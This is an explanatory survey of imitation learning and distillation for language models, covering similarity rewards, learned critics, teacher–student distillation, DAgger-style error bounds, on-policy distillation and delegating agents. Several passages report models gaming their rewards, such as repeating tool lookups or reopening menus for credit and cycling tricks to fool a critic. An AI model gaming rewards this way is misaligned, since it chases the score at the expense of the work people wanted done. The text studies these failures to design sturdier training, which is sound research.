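*One Policy Is Enough* (2026) trained models to use chemistry software and found that copying an expert's sequence of calls to the software worked better than earning a reward for how well the model's own calls matched that sequence. On three base models, copying led by 0.3 to 9.0 points in choosing the right tools and by 5.5 to 8.5 points in the share of tasks passed. The paper's explanation is that copying teaches the model from every token of the expert's calls, while the reward reduces the comparison to one number. The reward also ignored the final written answer, which the copying model had learned to produce. This limitation applies to mathematics too, so rewarding similarity may be the better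 choice mainly when copying does harm.

*Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) compared two ways of measuring how similar a proposed code fix was to a human's. One measured how much of the text matched, and the other was a large language model's estimate of whether the two fixes meant the same thing. Both helped, but similarity of meaning helped more. Textual similarity tended to be unreliable below 0.5, where the correct but differently worded step in our example would fall.

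In tool use, too, a demonstration can prevent reward gaming. *STAR* (2026) describes an assistant that has already looked up an airport and must now answer a question about it. A grader that only checks whether each action looks valid gives full marks for looking up the airport again, so a learner can exploit it by making needless calls. If the grader instead compares each action with the best response, which is to answer directly, the repeated lookup scores zero.

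Similarity is safest as a reward if there is only one correct solution. The scheduling puzzles in *Limits of Generalization in RLVR* (2025) each have a single best sequence of activities, so one of the paper's rewards can give partial credit for every correct item up to the first mistake. If several sequences are correct, a designer can combine similarity with a check of the result. *EnvFactory* (2026) does this for tool use, because an agent can often look up two facts in either order. Its reward is a weighted average of how well the tool calls match a reference and whether the database ends up in the right state, minus a penalty for long sequences.

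Matching whole attempts against a demonstration can also reward repetition. If opening a menu resembles one of the expert's steps, an agent could collect the reward repeatedly by reopening it. *Semantic Consistency Policy Optimization for Reinforcement Learning of LLM Agents* (2026) therefore gives credit only for progress along the demonstration and never credits the same reference step twice.

### Learning to compare solutions

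A model can learn to score similarity instead of using a fixed formula. This is adversarial imitation again, where Eva tries to tell the learner's solutions from the expert's. If the expert writes "Hence" and the learner writes "So", she can tell them apart by that word without looking at the mathematics.

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, try to prevent this by changing the examples from which Eva learns. The good examples are the expert's solutions and any of the learner's solutions that reach the same final answer. The bad ones are the learner's other solutions and copies of the expert's solutions with errors added. Since both groups contain both writing styles, style is no longer a reliable clue. If the trained critic gives a probability D that a piece of text belongs to a good solution,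 the reward is

$$\ln D-\ln(1-D),$$

which is 0 when D is 0.5 and about 2.2 when D is 0.9.

They describe this as learning without a verifier. On GSM8K, though, the critic can compare the learner's final answer with the expert's, as an answer checker does, so it has the same information about correctness. Unlike an answer checker, it also scores the reasoning.

In three versions of the method, the critic scored only the end of a solution, every fifteenth token, or every token. On GSM8K with a 7-billion-parameter model, these reached 85.8%, 78.8% and 38.4% accuracy respectively, compared with 70.1% for copying. Across three models and three sets of questions, the best version beat copying in seven of nine cases, although choosing the best of three after seeing the results favours the new method. Scoring only the end usually worked best. Frequent scores can show where an argument goes wrong,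 but they were harder to train on. Deng and colleagues found a small advantage in scoring each step, so the value of finer grading seems to depend on how the grades are produced.

Cai and colleagues show the critic the expert's and the learner's answers to the same question together, and the critic must say which is the expert's or declare a tie. The learner earns a full reward when the critic picks the wrong answer and a partial reward for a tie. They use reinforcement learning to train a single language model as both learner and critic.

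They tested this on Countdown, a puzzle in which the learner has to make 24 from four numbers, and on DeepMath, a large collection of mathematics problems. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

| Training | Countdown, 1.5B | DeepMath, 1.5B | DeepMath, 3B | DeepMath, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0 | 29.6 | 39.4 | 44.2 |
| Copying expert answers | 40.7 | 35.7 | 39.0 | 42.3 |
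| Reward from the learned critic | 54.4 | 41.3 | 49.1 | 57.5 |
| Reward for final answers | 57.7 | 50.9 | 55.8 | 66.2 |

The critic did much better than copying in every case. On Countdown, where a solution can be verified with a little arithmetic, it nearly matched the answer checker but needed more training to do so. On DeepMath, where checking an answer can be as hard as finding it, it fell 7 to 10 points short. Access to the expert's answer may make grading easier, because the critic can detect that two results disagree without solving the problem.

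The tie option matters because a learner may eventually write answers as good as the expert's. Without it, the critic would have to guess, which would reward the learner at random. In the DeepMath experiments, the critic received 1 point for identifying the expert and about 0.55 for a tie, so a tie was the better choice whenever its chance of identifying the expert was below about 55%. Style can still matter, because a critic that can recognize the expert's phrasing 60% of the time scores higher on average by picking an answer than by declaring a tie, even if both answers are equally good.

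The learner also exploited the critic by cycling through a fixed set of tricks, returning to old ones once the critic no longer detected them. Cai and colleagues' remedy, which resembles Abbeel and Ng's, is to store the learner's old answers and draw half of the critic's training examples from them. Without this store, the smallest model's accuracy on DeepMath fell from 41.3% to 35.4%, about the same as with copying.

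Cai and colleagues intend the method for tasks with no answer to check, and tried it on writing poems. GPT-5, as judge, preferred the 7-billion-parameter model's poems to the experts' poems 25% of the time, compared with 5.9% for a model that had learned by copying. But the rewards of both the learner and the critic fluctuated during training. Cai and colleagues leave open how much of this comes from a fault in the method and how much from there being several equally good ways to write a poem.

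## Small language models taught by stronger ones

When Deng and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model to copy the solutions of the much larger DeepSeek R1, its average mathematics score fell by about a third. *Where Do Distilled Students Store Thinking?* (2026) still describes training on the long solutions of models like R1 as the main way to teach small models to reason. These small models are a present-day version of Ought's imperfect learner, because they may be too small to reproduce the teacher's behaviour even though it is recorded word for word.

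### Long solutions and short ones

Li, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Small Models Struggle to Learn from Strong Reasoners*, trained ten models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on solutions to the 7,500 training problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics questions. They compared two pairs of teacher models. In the first pair, both teachers had 32 billion parameters, but one wrote long solutions that try several approaches and revisit earlier steps, while the other wrote short ones. In the second pair, one teacher had 72 billion parameters and the other 3 billion. The researchers kept only the problems that both teachers in a pair had solved correctly.

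The table gives the average score on five sets of mathematics problems for the learners from the Qwen2.5 family.

| Learner's parameters | Long solutions | Short solutions | 72B teacher | 3B teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 14.8 | 19.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| 1.5 billion | 27.0 | 34.2 | 32.2 | 33.0 |
| 3 billion | 40.3 | 43.4 | 39.7 | 39.4 |
| 7 billion | 48.9 | 47.2 | 48.9 | 42.3 |
| 14 billion | 59.2 | 54.3 | 52.9 | 49.9 |
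| 32 billion | 73.0 | 59.3 | 59.5 | 53.0 |

Small models learned more from short solutions and large models from long ones. The switch happened between 3 and 7 billion parameters here, and between 3 and 8 billion in the Llama family. Only the models with 0.5, 1 and 1.5 billion parameters did worse with the strong teacher than with the small one. In the 3-billion row, the small teacher and the learner were the same model, and it did about as well copying its own correct solutions as copying those of a model 24 times its size.

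Each score comes from one attempt per problem. One more correct answer on AIME raises the five-part average by 0.7 points, so the smallest differences in the table mean little.

In one example, a model trained on long solutions kept repeating its thoughts and never stopped, while one trained on short solutions gave a wrong answer. Li and colleagues found that the words most affected by training were largely stylistic, such as "wait" and "but". They suspect that small models lack the mathematical knowledge to follow a strong reasoner. Training on long solutions hurt a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model much less than a general model of the same size, so size isn't the only factor.

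Mixing the demonstrations helped. With one long solution for every four short ones, the 3-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 45.9, compared with 43.4 for short solutions alone. Its answers averaged 1,249 tokens, compared with 3,385 after training on long solutions and 576 after short ones. Mixing solutions from the large and small teachers in the same proportion gave 45.8, about six points more than training on either teacher's solutions alone. This suggests that the large teacher's solutions were not simply beyond the learner. A 3-billion-parameter Llama model also improved, from 33.3 with the best single source to 35.1 with a mixture. These results may make the method look slightly better than it is, because one part in five was the proportion that scored highest on these same tests.

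### Too little capacity, or too few examples?

In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on different numbers of R1's long solutions, from 8,000 to 220,000. They compared each model's score after training with its score before.

After training on 8,000 solutions, models of every size got worse. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model kept only about a quarter of its original accuracy, and even the 14-billion-parameter model fell from 50% to 45%. Accuracy rose again as the number of solutions grew. The 14-billion-parameter model was well above its starting point after 16,000 solutions, and the 1.5-billion-parameter model was slightly above it after 32,000. Two models never regained their original accuracy. After 220,000 solutions, the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored 11%, down from 14%, and the Gemma model scored 15%, down from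 24%.

Most of these models, then, lacked demonstrations rather than capacity. Only the two smallest plausibly lacked capacity, and more data might have helped them too. A shortage of demonstrations may also have affected the earlier results, since Li and colleagues used at most 7,500 solutions and Deng and colleagues trained their model on only 1,000 questions.

Luo and colleagues think the models copied the look of long reasoning before they learned to reason. Training on 8,000 solutions raised the share of the Qwen models' answers that contained remarks such as "wait, let me check" from under 5% to about 75%. For the 1.5- and 3-billion-parameter models, these answers were about 2,000 tokens longer than the rest. To test whether the extra length did harm, the researchers wrote arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require only calculation. After the same training, the 7-billion-parameter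 model's accuracy on these problems dropped by 30% and its answers grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens, with each additional calculation giving it another chance to make a mistake.

The number of long demonstrations also affected later reinforcement learning. Training on a few could leave a small model worse prepared for reinforcement learning, while training on many made that stage faster and more successful, even if copying the demonstrations had lowered the model's score at first.

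### Finding a teacher the learner can follow

A stronger teacher does not always produce a better learner. *Which Reasoning Trajectories Teach Students to Reason Better?* (2026) found that teachers with 671 and 235 billion parameters often produced worse learners than one with 32 billion. But a 4-billion-parameter teacher could also be a poor choice for a 14-billion-parameter learner, and teachers from a distant model family often did badly. The study found no simple rule for matching teachers to learners.

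One alternative is to test each solution on the learner. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) gives the learner part of a correct solution and measures how often it can finish the rest. A learner that succeeds in eight attempts out of ten can evidently use those steps, but if it never succeeds, even a correct solution may be a poor training example for it.

Another approach is to change the teacher, as Wei Dai suggested for amplified overseers. *TeacherGRPO* (2026) uses reinforcement learning to push a teacher towards reasoning that its learner can approximate, and reports that this produces better learners. Training the teacher only to match the learner destroyed the teacher's ability to reason. Christiano's "meeting halfway" guards against this by requiring the demonstrator to accomplish the task every time.

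### Copying R1 compared with learning from reward

The strongest evidence for copying comes from *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a paper by R1's developer that compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. One model received more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and science problems. The other copied 800,000 samples generated with R1 and had no reinforcement learning. The table also includes smaller models that copied the same samples. Scores are percentages of problems solved in a single attempt.

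| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B, reinforcement learning | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| 32B, copying R1 | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |
| 14B, copying R1 | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 | 53.1 |
| 7B, copying R1 | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 | 37.6 |
| 1.5B, copying R1 | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 | 16.9 |
| R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 | 65.9 |

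At 32 billion parameters, the model trained by copying its teacher beat the one trained on reward on every test. On the AIME problems, even the 7-billion-parameter copy beat the much larger model trained on reward. Smaller copies fell further behind their teacher. On AIME, the gap was 7 points at 32 billion parameters and 51 points at 1.5 billion.

DeepSeek concluded that small models get excellent results from copying a more powerful model, while large-scale reinforcement learning on a small model takes enormous computing power and may still not do as well. But it also concluded that "advancing beyond the boundaries of human intelligence" may require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning.

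So an inexact copy can be far better than a model trained on reward from the start. This doesn't refute Ought, which argued that the learner needs a ranking of its imperfect copies, not that a ranking is enough. The comparison was also uneven, because R1 had itself learned to reason largely through reinforcement learning on a base model with 671 billion parameters. The copying model received the results of that search, while the model trained on reward was much smaller than R1 and had to search for itself. The company expected that adding reinforcement learning after copying would improve the copies substantially, but didn't try it.

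Early in the project, reinforcement learning had failed on two smaller models, with 7 billion and 16 billion parameters. Their answers grew longer and more repetitive but no more accurate. A 7-billion-parameter model specialized in mathematics did improve, reaching 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the ordinary version. As in the experiments of Li and colleagues, a small model's existing knowledge of mathematics affected the result.

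DeepSeek's results for copying don't conflict much with Li and colleagues' results on small learners. DeepSeek trained its 1.5-billion-parameter model on 800,000 samples, more than a hundred times as many as Li and colleagues used. It didn't try short solutions or weaker teachers for comparison, so those might have served the smallest model even better.

### One mistake in a hundred steps

If a learner has an independent 1% chance of making a mistake at each step, it will complete 100 steps without an error with probability 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%. R1 wrote an average of 8,793 tokens per problem on a set of competition problems. If a single wrong token ruined a solution, a learner would need an error rate below about one in 12,700 tokens to get half of its solutions of this length right. In practice, many mistakes are harmless, and a model can sometimes notice one and go back.

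The calculation also leaves out how one mistake can make another more likely. A car that imitates a careful driver may drift a little towards the verge. The careful driver never did this, so the demonstrations don't show how to steer back.

Ross and Bagnell worked out in 2010 how much this can cost. Their result is the starting point of Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*. Suppose a task has H steps, each worth between 0 and 1 point, and the learner disagrees with the expert with probability ε at each step along the expert's own path. In the worst case, the first mistake loses every remaining point. A mistake at the first step then costs H points, one at the second step costs H − 1, and so on. If J again stands for expected total reward, and π<sub>E</sub> and π for the expert's and the learner's policies, we get

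$$J(\pi_E)-J(\pi)\ \le\ \varepsilon\,\big[H+(H-1)+\dots+1\big]=\varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}\ \le\ \varepsilon H^2 .$$

Doubling the length of a task roughly quadruples the loss. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task can lose about 5 points and a 200-step task about 20.

DAgger, an algorithm that Ross and others published soon afterwards, deals with the missing examples directly.

1. The learner attempts the task.
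2. The expert states what he or she would have done in each situation that the learner reached.
3. The program adds these answers to the demonstrations, trains the learner again, and returns to the first step.

The drifting car now gets examples of how to steer back to the middle. If one wrong action loses at most μ points when the expert takes over straight afterwards, the total loss is only about μεH. With ε = 0.001 and μ = 1, that is 0.1 points over 100 steps and 0.2 over 200. But if a mistake can't be undone, as when the car drives off a cliff, μ may be as large as H and the advantage disappears. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) proves that without further assumptions, no algorithm can avoid the quadratic growth, even one that interacts with its environment while it learns. In a state it has never seen, a learner doesn't know what the expert would do or where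 each of its actions would lead.

### When length does no harm

The quadratic bound takes the error rate ε as given. Foster and colleagues show that ordinary copying can do much better under certain conditions.

- The learner trains to make the recorded actions as probable as possible, which is how language models learn from demonstrations.
- It uses the same parameters at every step, as language models also do.
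- The total reward R doesn't grow with the length of the task. For example, an answer might earn one point if it is correct, however long it is.
- The learner can represent the expert's policy exactly.

If the expert always acts the same way in the same situation, the learner's shortfall is then at most of the order of

$$\frac{R\,\ln|\Pi|}{n},$$

where n is the number of demonstrations and |Π| is the number of policies that the learner could adopt. H doesn't appear in the formula. If every step can earn a point instead, R equals H, so the shortfall grows in proportion to the length but not to its square.

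This is consistent with the 37% calculation because longer demonstrations also contain more evidence. If a candidate policy departs from the expert's in 1% of steps, a 100-step demonstration exposes at least one of its mistakes 63% of the time, and a 1,000-step demonstration nearly always does. Training on longer demonstrations will therefore rule out this candidate sooner, and the remaining policies will make fewer mistakes per step.

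In experiments on a simulated walking robot and the Atari game BeamRider, the learners fell no further behind the expert as the tasks got longer, as the theory predicts. Tests on text generation gave broadly similar but less clear results. Foster and colleagues also prove that, under these conditions, consulting the expert during training can't improve on ordinary copying without further assumptions about the policies. Any general advantage of methods like DAgger must come from something else, such as better exploration or helping a learner that cannot represent the expert.

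### Learners that cannot represent the teacher

A small model that copies a large one may violate the last condition. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues study this misspecification in robots. They point out that earlier efficient methods of interactive imitation greatly reduce exploration by letting the learner practise from states the expert visited. But they add that the case for this shortcut assumes that the expert's policy is the best one available to the learner.

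Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, ask what happens to text generation in this case, and mention a weak model learning from a powerful teacher as an example. They measure the difference between two distributions over whole answers, P and Q, by the squared Hellinger distance,

$$D^2(P,Q)=\sum_x\big(\sqrt{P(x)}-\sqrt{Q(x)}\big)^2,$$

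which is 0 if the distributions are identical and 2 if they have no outcome in common. Suppose the best model that the learner could become is at distance ε² from the teacher. Ordinary training on the next token can miss that model and settle on one whose distance is of the order of ε²H, however many demonstrations it receives. If ε² is 0.001, for instance, answers of 100 tokens could end up around 0.1 from the teacher's, although the learner has the capacity to get a hundred times closer.

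Rohatgi and colleagues then look for a way to avoid this. The demonstrations contain enough information to find a model within a constant factor of the best, but the known method takes too much computation to be practical. An improved form of next-token training can keep the factor roughly proportional to H. In general, no method that adds up a separate loss for each token can do better, even if it consults the expert during training. For a simple class of models, a standard assumption from cryptography implies that no efficient algorithm can do much better. If these models have only two possible tokens, an efficient algorithm can reduce the factor to about H/K for any fixed K, although a larger K takes more computation.

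These worst-case results show that even with more demonstrations, a limited learner may not find the best imitation it is capable of. They don't predict that every small model will fail on long answers, and DeepSeek's 32-billion-parameter student model did not.

### The learner writes and the teacher scores

On-policy distillation applies DAgger's idea to language models. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2023) proposed training the learner on its own answers, with the teacher's probabilities as a guide. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* explains the common version.

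1. The learner writes an answer, or part of one.
2. The teacher reads it and calculates how probable each token would have been if the teacher had been writing. It doesn't write anything itself, so this takes only one pass through the model.
3. Each token earns the reward ln p<sub>T</sub> − ln p<sub>L</sub>, where p<sub>T</sub> is the probability that the teacher gave it and p<sub>L</sub> the probability that the learner gave it.
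4. The learner trains on these rewards by reinforcement learning.

If the learner chose a token to which it gave a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.05, the reward is ln(0.05/0.5), or about −2.3. If the learner gave it 0.2 and the teacher 0.6, the reward is ln(0.6/0.2), or about 1.1. The average reward over the learner's own choices is −KL(learner ‖ teacher), so raising the reward lowers the divergence. The company trained each token only on its own reward, as MONA does with each action, because it found no benefit in crediting a token with the rewards of later ones.

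One example asks about ice cubes in a hot frying pan. The learner treats the question as an arithmetic problem and does not account for the ice melting. The teacher, which solves the question correctly, gives its worst scores to the words that begin the misguided lines of reasoning. It hardly penalizes the wrong final answer, because that answer is predictable from the preceding text. A program that checks only the final answer would mark it wrong but would not single out the words that led to it.

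### What the order of the KL divergence changes

Ordinary copying minimizes KL(teacher ‖ learner), while on-policy distillation minimizes KL(learner ‖ teacher). The order matters most when the learner can't match the teacher.

To solve the earlier equation, 3x + 5 = 20, the teacher either subtracts 5 and then divides by 3, or divides by 3 and then subtracts 5/3. It uses each of these correct methods 49% of the time. In the remaining 2% of cases, it wrongly combines the first step of one method with the second step of the other, with 1% for each combination. Suppose the learner is too limited to make its second step depend on its first. It can only adjust how often it begins with "subtract 5" and how often it finishes with "divide by 3".

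| What the learner does | Share of wrong combinations | KL(teacher ‖ learner) | KL(learner ‖ teacher) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses each step half the time | 50% | 0.60 | 1.27 |
| Chooses "subtract 5" and "divide by 3" 97.6% of the time | 5% | 2.96 | 0.67 |

The first row is the best this learner can do by KL(teacher ‖ learner), which heavily penalizes it for rarely or never using a method that the teacher uses often. The learner therefore tries to cover both methods and gets half its solutions wrong. The second row is the best it can do by KL(learner ‖ teacher), although favoring the other method instead would be equally good. This order penalizes the learner for doing what the teacher wouldn't. As *Muted Distillation* (2026) explains, it doesn't penalize the learner for dropping one of the teacher's methods. The second order is therefore better for a learner that can use only one method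 well.

That isn't always so, since the second order favoured a block-stacking robot that always failed. Similarly, if a teacher occasionally gives up on a problem and the learner can solve it only by a clumsy method the teacher never uses, the second order may favour a learner that always gives up. *On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* compared several divergences, including some between the two orders, and found that the best choice depends on the task.

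### Imitation with a grade

On-policy distillation is imitation because the teacher's behaviour is the only standard, and nobody checks whether the answer is right. It is also grading because the teacher scores what the learner wrote. These scores compare attempts the learner can make, which a recorded demonstration doesn't do. A step scores well if the teacher might have written it, so a correct step isn't punished just for differing from one solution, as it would be under a reward for matching the expert's wording.

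But this ranks answers by probability, not usefulness. When the small network can't reliably multiply 384 by 19, a good teacher is almost certain to say 7,296 and gives every other answer a tiny probability. If 7,295 gets one in a million and 1,296 gets two in a million, the learner will score better by saying 1,296, even though 7,295 is off by only one and would be more useful to the shopkeeper.

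Thinking Machines call the reward "unhackable", because a low divergence always means that the teacher considers the learner's behaviour likely. That seems right when the divergence is low. But a limited learner may never reach a low divergence, and the mistakes it keeps then depend on probabilities like those for 7,295 and 1,296. The teacher may also be a poor judge of text it would never have written, as the lenient score for the final answer about the ice cubes suggests. *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation* (2026) treats the method as maximizing a reward that comes from the teacher, and argues that researchers have to check how reliable this reward is on the learner's own answers. It is also unclear whether the method avoids the barrier that Rohatgi and colleagues found, since it too adds up a loss for each token.

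### Costs and scores

In the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), Alibaba's Qwen team first trained an 8-billion-parameter model to copy a stronger model's answers, then continued training it with one of two methods.

| Training | AIME 2024 | GPQA Diamond | GPU hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the teacher's answers | 55.0% | 55.6% | not reported |
| Copying, then reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 61.3% | 17,920 |
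| Copying, then on-policy distillation | 74.4% | 63.3% | 1,800 |

On-policy distillation gave better results with a tenth of the computation, though that figure presumably excludes training the teacher. The Qwen team also found that distillation raised the share of problems that a model solves at least once in 64 attempts. This is reassuring because a method that lets the learner drop some of the teacher's approaches might have left it with too few.

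Thinking Machines repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter base model from the same family. After copying solutions to 400,000 problems, the model scored 60% on AIME 2024. On-policy distillation raised this to 70% in about 150 steps, using about 77,000 problems with four attempts at each. The company extrapolated from the scores reached with fewer problems and estimated that ordinary copying would need about 2 million problems to reach 70%. By that estimate, on-policy distillation took roughly a ninth of the computation if the teacher's solutions already existed, and roughly a thirtieth if the teacher still had to write them.

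The teacher's size is a more important reservation for the question of capacity. The company based its costs on a 32-billion-parameter teacher but used an 8-billion-parameter one because it worked slightly better. That teacher was fully trained and the same size as the learner, so the learner had no obvious lack of capacity to overcome.

Another of the company's results comes closer to testing this. LoRA trains a small number of added parameters and leaves the model's original ones alone, which uses fewer computing resources but limits how much the model can change. A LoRA model was 13% behind one whose parameters had all been trained after ordinary copying, but only 6% behind after on-policy distillation. One would expect this if a limited learner gains more from having its own attempts scored than from additional demonstrations, though it is a single comparison.

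The teacher can score only what the learner writes, so new behaviour has to be introduced first. These experiments did that with ordinary copying, as OpenAI's did with book summaries. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* identifies two further conditions for success, since a higher score alone doesn't make a model a useful teacher. The teacher and the learner should think in compatible ways, and the teacher must be able to do something that the learner hasn't already met in training.

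Comparing the two models' probabilities for every possible token can also take more memory than is practical for some systems, so *Muted Distillation* estimates the divergence from the one token that the learner chose. *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) describes a token-by-token reward based on this estimate as the usual way to turn on-policy distillation into reinforcement learning.

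### A model as its own teacher

The teacher doesn't have to be larger than the learner. LMSYS, which develops open-source software for language models, trained a 35-billion-parameter model this way on a single machine with eight graphics processors. *OPD Support in Miles* (LMSYS, 2026) reports that, with no reward for solving the tasks, the model learned to reason more briefly, like its teacher, and kept its performance. LMSYS's software can also add such a reward to the teacher's scores.

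*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) uses one model as both learner and teacher. The learner sees only the problem, while the teacher also sees the reference solution. The learner writes an attempt, and the teacher provides the probabilities for each next token. This method needs neither a stronger model nor a separate reward model. It assumes that a model can recognize good steps after reading the solution, even if it couldn't have found them alone.

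Here the learner and its teacher have the same capacity, but the learner may still be unable to copy the teacher because it has less information. Suppose the reference solution to a puzzle begins "Try x = 7". The informed copy will rate 7 highly as a first guess, but the learner can't infer from the problem why it should be 7 rather than 4, just as the self-driving car can't read a driver's hand signals. Training on the copy's ratings could teach the learner to guess confidently.

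*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) addresses this by training both roles together. The informed copy is rewarded for solving the task but has to stay close to what the uninformed copy would do, while the uninformed copy learns from its solutions. As with Christiano's Hugh and Arthur, the demonstrator has to succeed in a way the learner could have managed. Training would penalize an informed copy that always opened with an unexplained 7, so it would do better to work out the number first.

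## Language-model agents that delegate parts of a task

The teachers in these experiments showed small models how to solve a problem alone. A demonstration can also show a model what to pass to other model calls and how to combine their answers. In OpenAI's book experiment, a program made those choices, and in Ought's experiments, people made them. Some newer systems leave them to a language model, which then also has to learn how to divide the task.

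In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) taught a small model to delegate by training it to imitate a larger one. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, used reinforcement learning to train a model that directs up to 100 others.

### Keeping the text outside the model

A recursive language model (RLM) stores a long text as a variable in a Python session instead of reading it from beginning to end. The system gives the main model, called the root, only the text's length, its beginning and instructions for accessing the rest. The root then works in a loop.

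1. The root writes some code, for instance to print a passage or cut the text into parts.
2. The session runs the code, which can send any part of the text to a language model and store the reply.
3. The root sees a shortened version of whatever the code printed, and writes more code.
4. The loop ends when the root gives an answer or names the variable that contains it.

Suppose a shop has 400 letters from customers and wants to know how many complain about late delivery. The root can write a few lines of code that send each letter to a model with the question "Does this letter complain about late delivery?" and count the yes replies. Earlier systems had the main model write out every request itself, which limits how many it can make.

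Zhang and colleagues tested this with GPT-5, which called the smaller GPT-5-mini, and with Qwen3-Coder, an open model with 480 billion parameters. They also tried a version that could write code but couldn't call other models. The questions in CodeQA are about collections of program files, and those in BrowseComp-Plus need facts from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires a judgement about nearly every entry in a long list, and OOLONG-Pairs about nearly every pair of entries.

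| Test | GPT-5 alone | With code | With code and calls | Qwen3-Coder alone | With code | With code and calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 20.0 | 66.0 | 56.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 0.0 | 46.0 | 44.7 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 36.0 | 43.5 | 48.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 0.1 | 17.3 | 23.1 |

Much of the improvement came from keeping the text outside the model, even without delegation. Adding calls to other models raised GPT-5's scores on all four tests, but it raised Qwen3-Coder's on only two and lowered its CodeQA score by ten points. Small differences on OOLONG and OOLONG-Pairs mean little because the tests have only 50 and 20 questions, respectively. Qwen3-Coder also made thousands of calls on basic tasks until Zhang and colleagues added a warning to its instructions.

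Dividing a task badly can be worse than not dividing it. On LongCoT-mini, a set of problems made of interdependent parts, GPT-5.2 solved 26.0% of the mathematics problems alone but only 5.6% as an RLM. With hints about how to divide the problems, it solved 32.0%. So it is worth teaching a model how to divide problems, as well as giving it access to a Python session.

### Copying 1,072 records

Zhang and colleagues used Qwen3-Coder as the demonstrator and Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from the same family, as the learner. The demonstrator produced 2,250 records on 750 tasks with long texts. It delegated parts of the work to Qwen3-8B, so the records show how to divide work among helpers as weak as the learner.

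The researchers prepared the records in four steps.

1. They removed every record that scored zero or ended after a single turn, which left 1,072.
2. They split each record into turns. In each training example, the learner sees everything that has happened so far and copies what the root wrote next.
3. They removed turns with more than about 100,000 characters of history, which the small model couldn't read.
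4. A program looked for common mistakes in the demonstrator's use of the system and corrected them.

The last step dealt mainly with how the root returns its answer. `FINAL(...)` returns the text inside the brackets, while `FINAL_VAR(...)` returns the contents of a variable. If the shop's total of 137 is stored as `late`, then `FINAL(late)` returns the word "late" instead of the number. The demonstrator misused `FINAL` in 16% of turns and `FINAL_VAR` in 13%. A model trained to imitate these turns would have learned the mistakes too, and Zhang and colleagues found that correcting them made the final model much better.

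The learner was trained only on the root's turns. A general model can already answer an ordinary question such as whether one letter complains about late delivery, so the hard part was expected to be handling the session and deciding when to call. Training took 300 steps and 48 GPU-hours.

Across the four tests, the trained model's scores were a median of 28.3% higher than those of the untrained Qwen3-8B in the same system, and it worked more than three times as fast. The percentage is relative, so it would correspond to a rise from 10 to about 13. On the hardest test, OOLONG-Pairs, the trained model still scored far below the demonstrator. *Context As An External Variable*, an article about the paper, gives accuracies of 5.2% for the trained model, 0% for the ordinary Qwen3-8B, and 23.1 for the demonstrator.

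The tests differed from the training tasks, so the learner had picked up something general. It isn't clear how much of the gain came from dividing work better. Small models struggled in this system partly because they couldn't write code well enough, and some of the gain may come from learning the system's conventions, such as how to submit an answer.

The selection rules also didn't check whether a call was useful. Suppose the shop asks how many letters begin with "Dear Sir". One line of code can count them, but a record in which the demonstrator makes 400 calls would pass the first step if its answer earned some credit. Training would then make such calls more likely. The trained model's greater speed suggests that it didn't become more wasteful overall, though it may still make calls that a better demonstrator would have avoided.

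*SearchSwarm* (2026) applies the same approach to web research and mixes two kinds of record. In one, a single model plays both the main agent and its subagents (the model calls that carry out the parts), and the learner copies both roles. In the other, a stronger model directs a weaker one, and the learner copies only the stronger model. In both, training skips the text that tools and subagents send back, so the learner practises writing assignments and using the reports but doesn't learn to make up a report itself.

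### One trained orchestrator, many fixed subagents

*SwarmBench* (2026) uses the term "agent swarm" for a system in which one model, the orchestrator, plans a task, creates subagents as it goes and combines their results. The orchestrator can give each subagent its own role, tools and instructions, and several subagents can work at once. *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report by Moonshot's Kimi Team, describes how the company trained such an orchestrator with reinforcement learning.

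The orchestrator can search the web and run code itself. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a description of its role, and another that gives a subagent an assignment. The subagent returns a single message when it finishes. For example, to find the founding years of 20 museums, the orchestrator might create five subagents and assign four museums to each.

Training updates only the orchestrator. The subagents are fixed copies of earlier versions of the model, and the training treats their reports, like search results, as input to the orchestrator. The Kimi Team chose this design because training all the agents together tends to be unstable and the final result is a poor guide to which agents did well. If the list of museums has one wrong year, four of the five subagents may still have worked perfectly, and a correct list doesn't prove that all five did. To save computation,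 the team started with small subagents and moved to larger ones later.

Zhang and colleagues had also trained only the model that delegates, but that model learned by copying records. The orchestrator had to learn when dividing a task is worthwhile without records to copy.

### Three terms in the reward

For a task x and an answer y, the orchestrator's reward is

$$r(x,y)=\lambda_1\, r_{\text{parallel}}+\lambda_2\, r_{\text{finish}}+r_{\text{perf}}(x,y).$$

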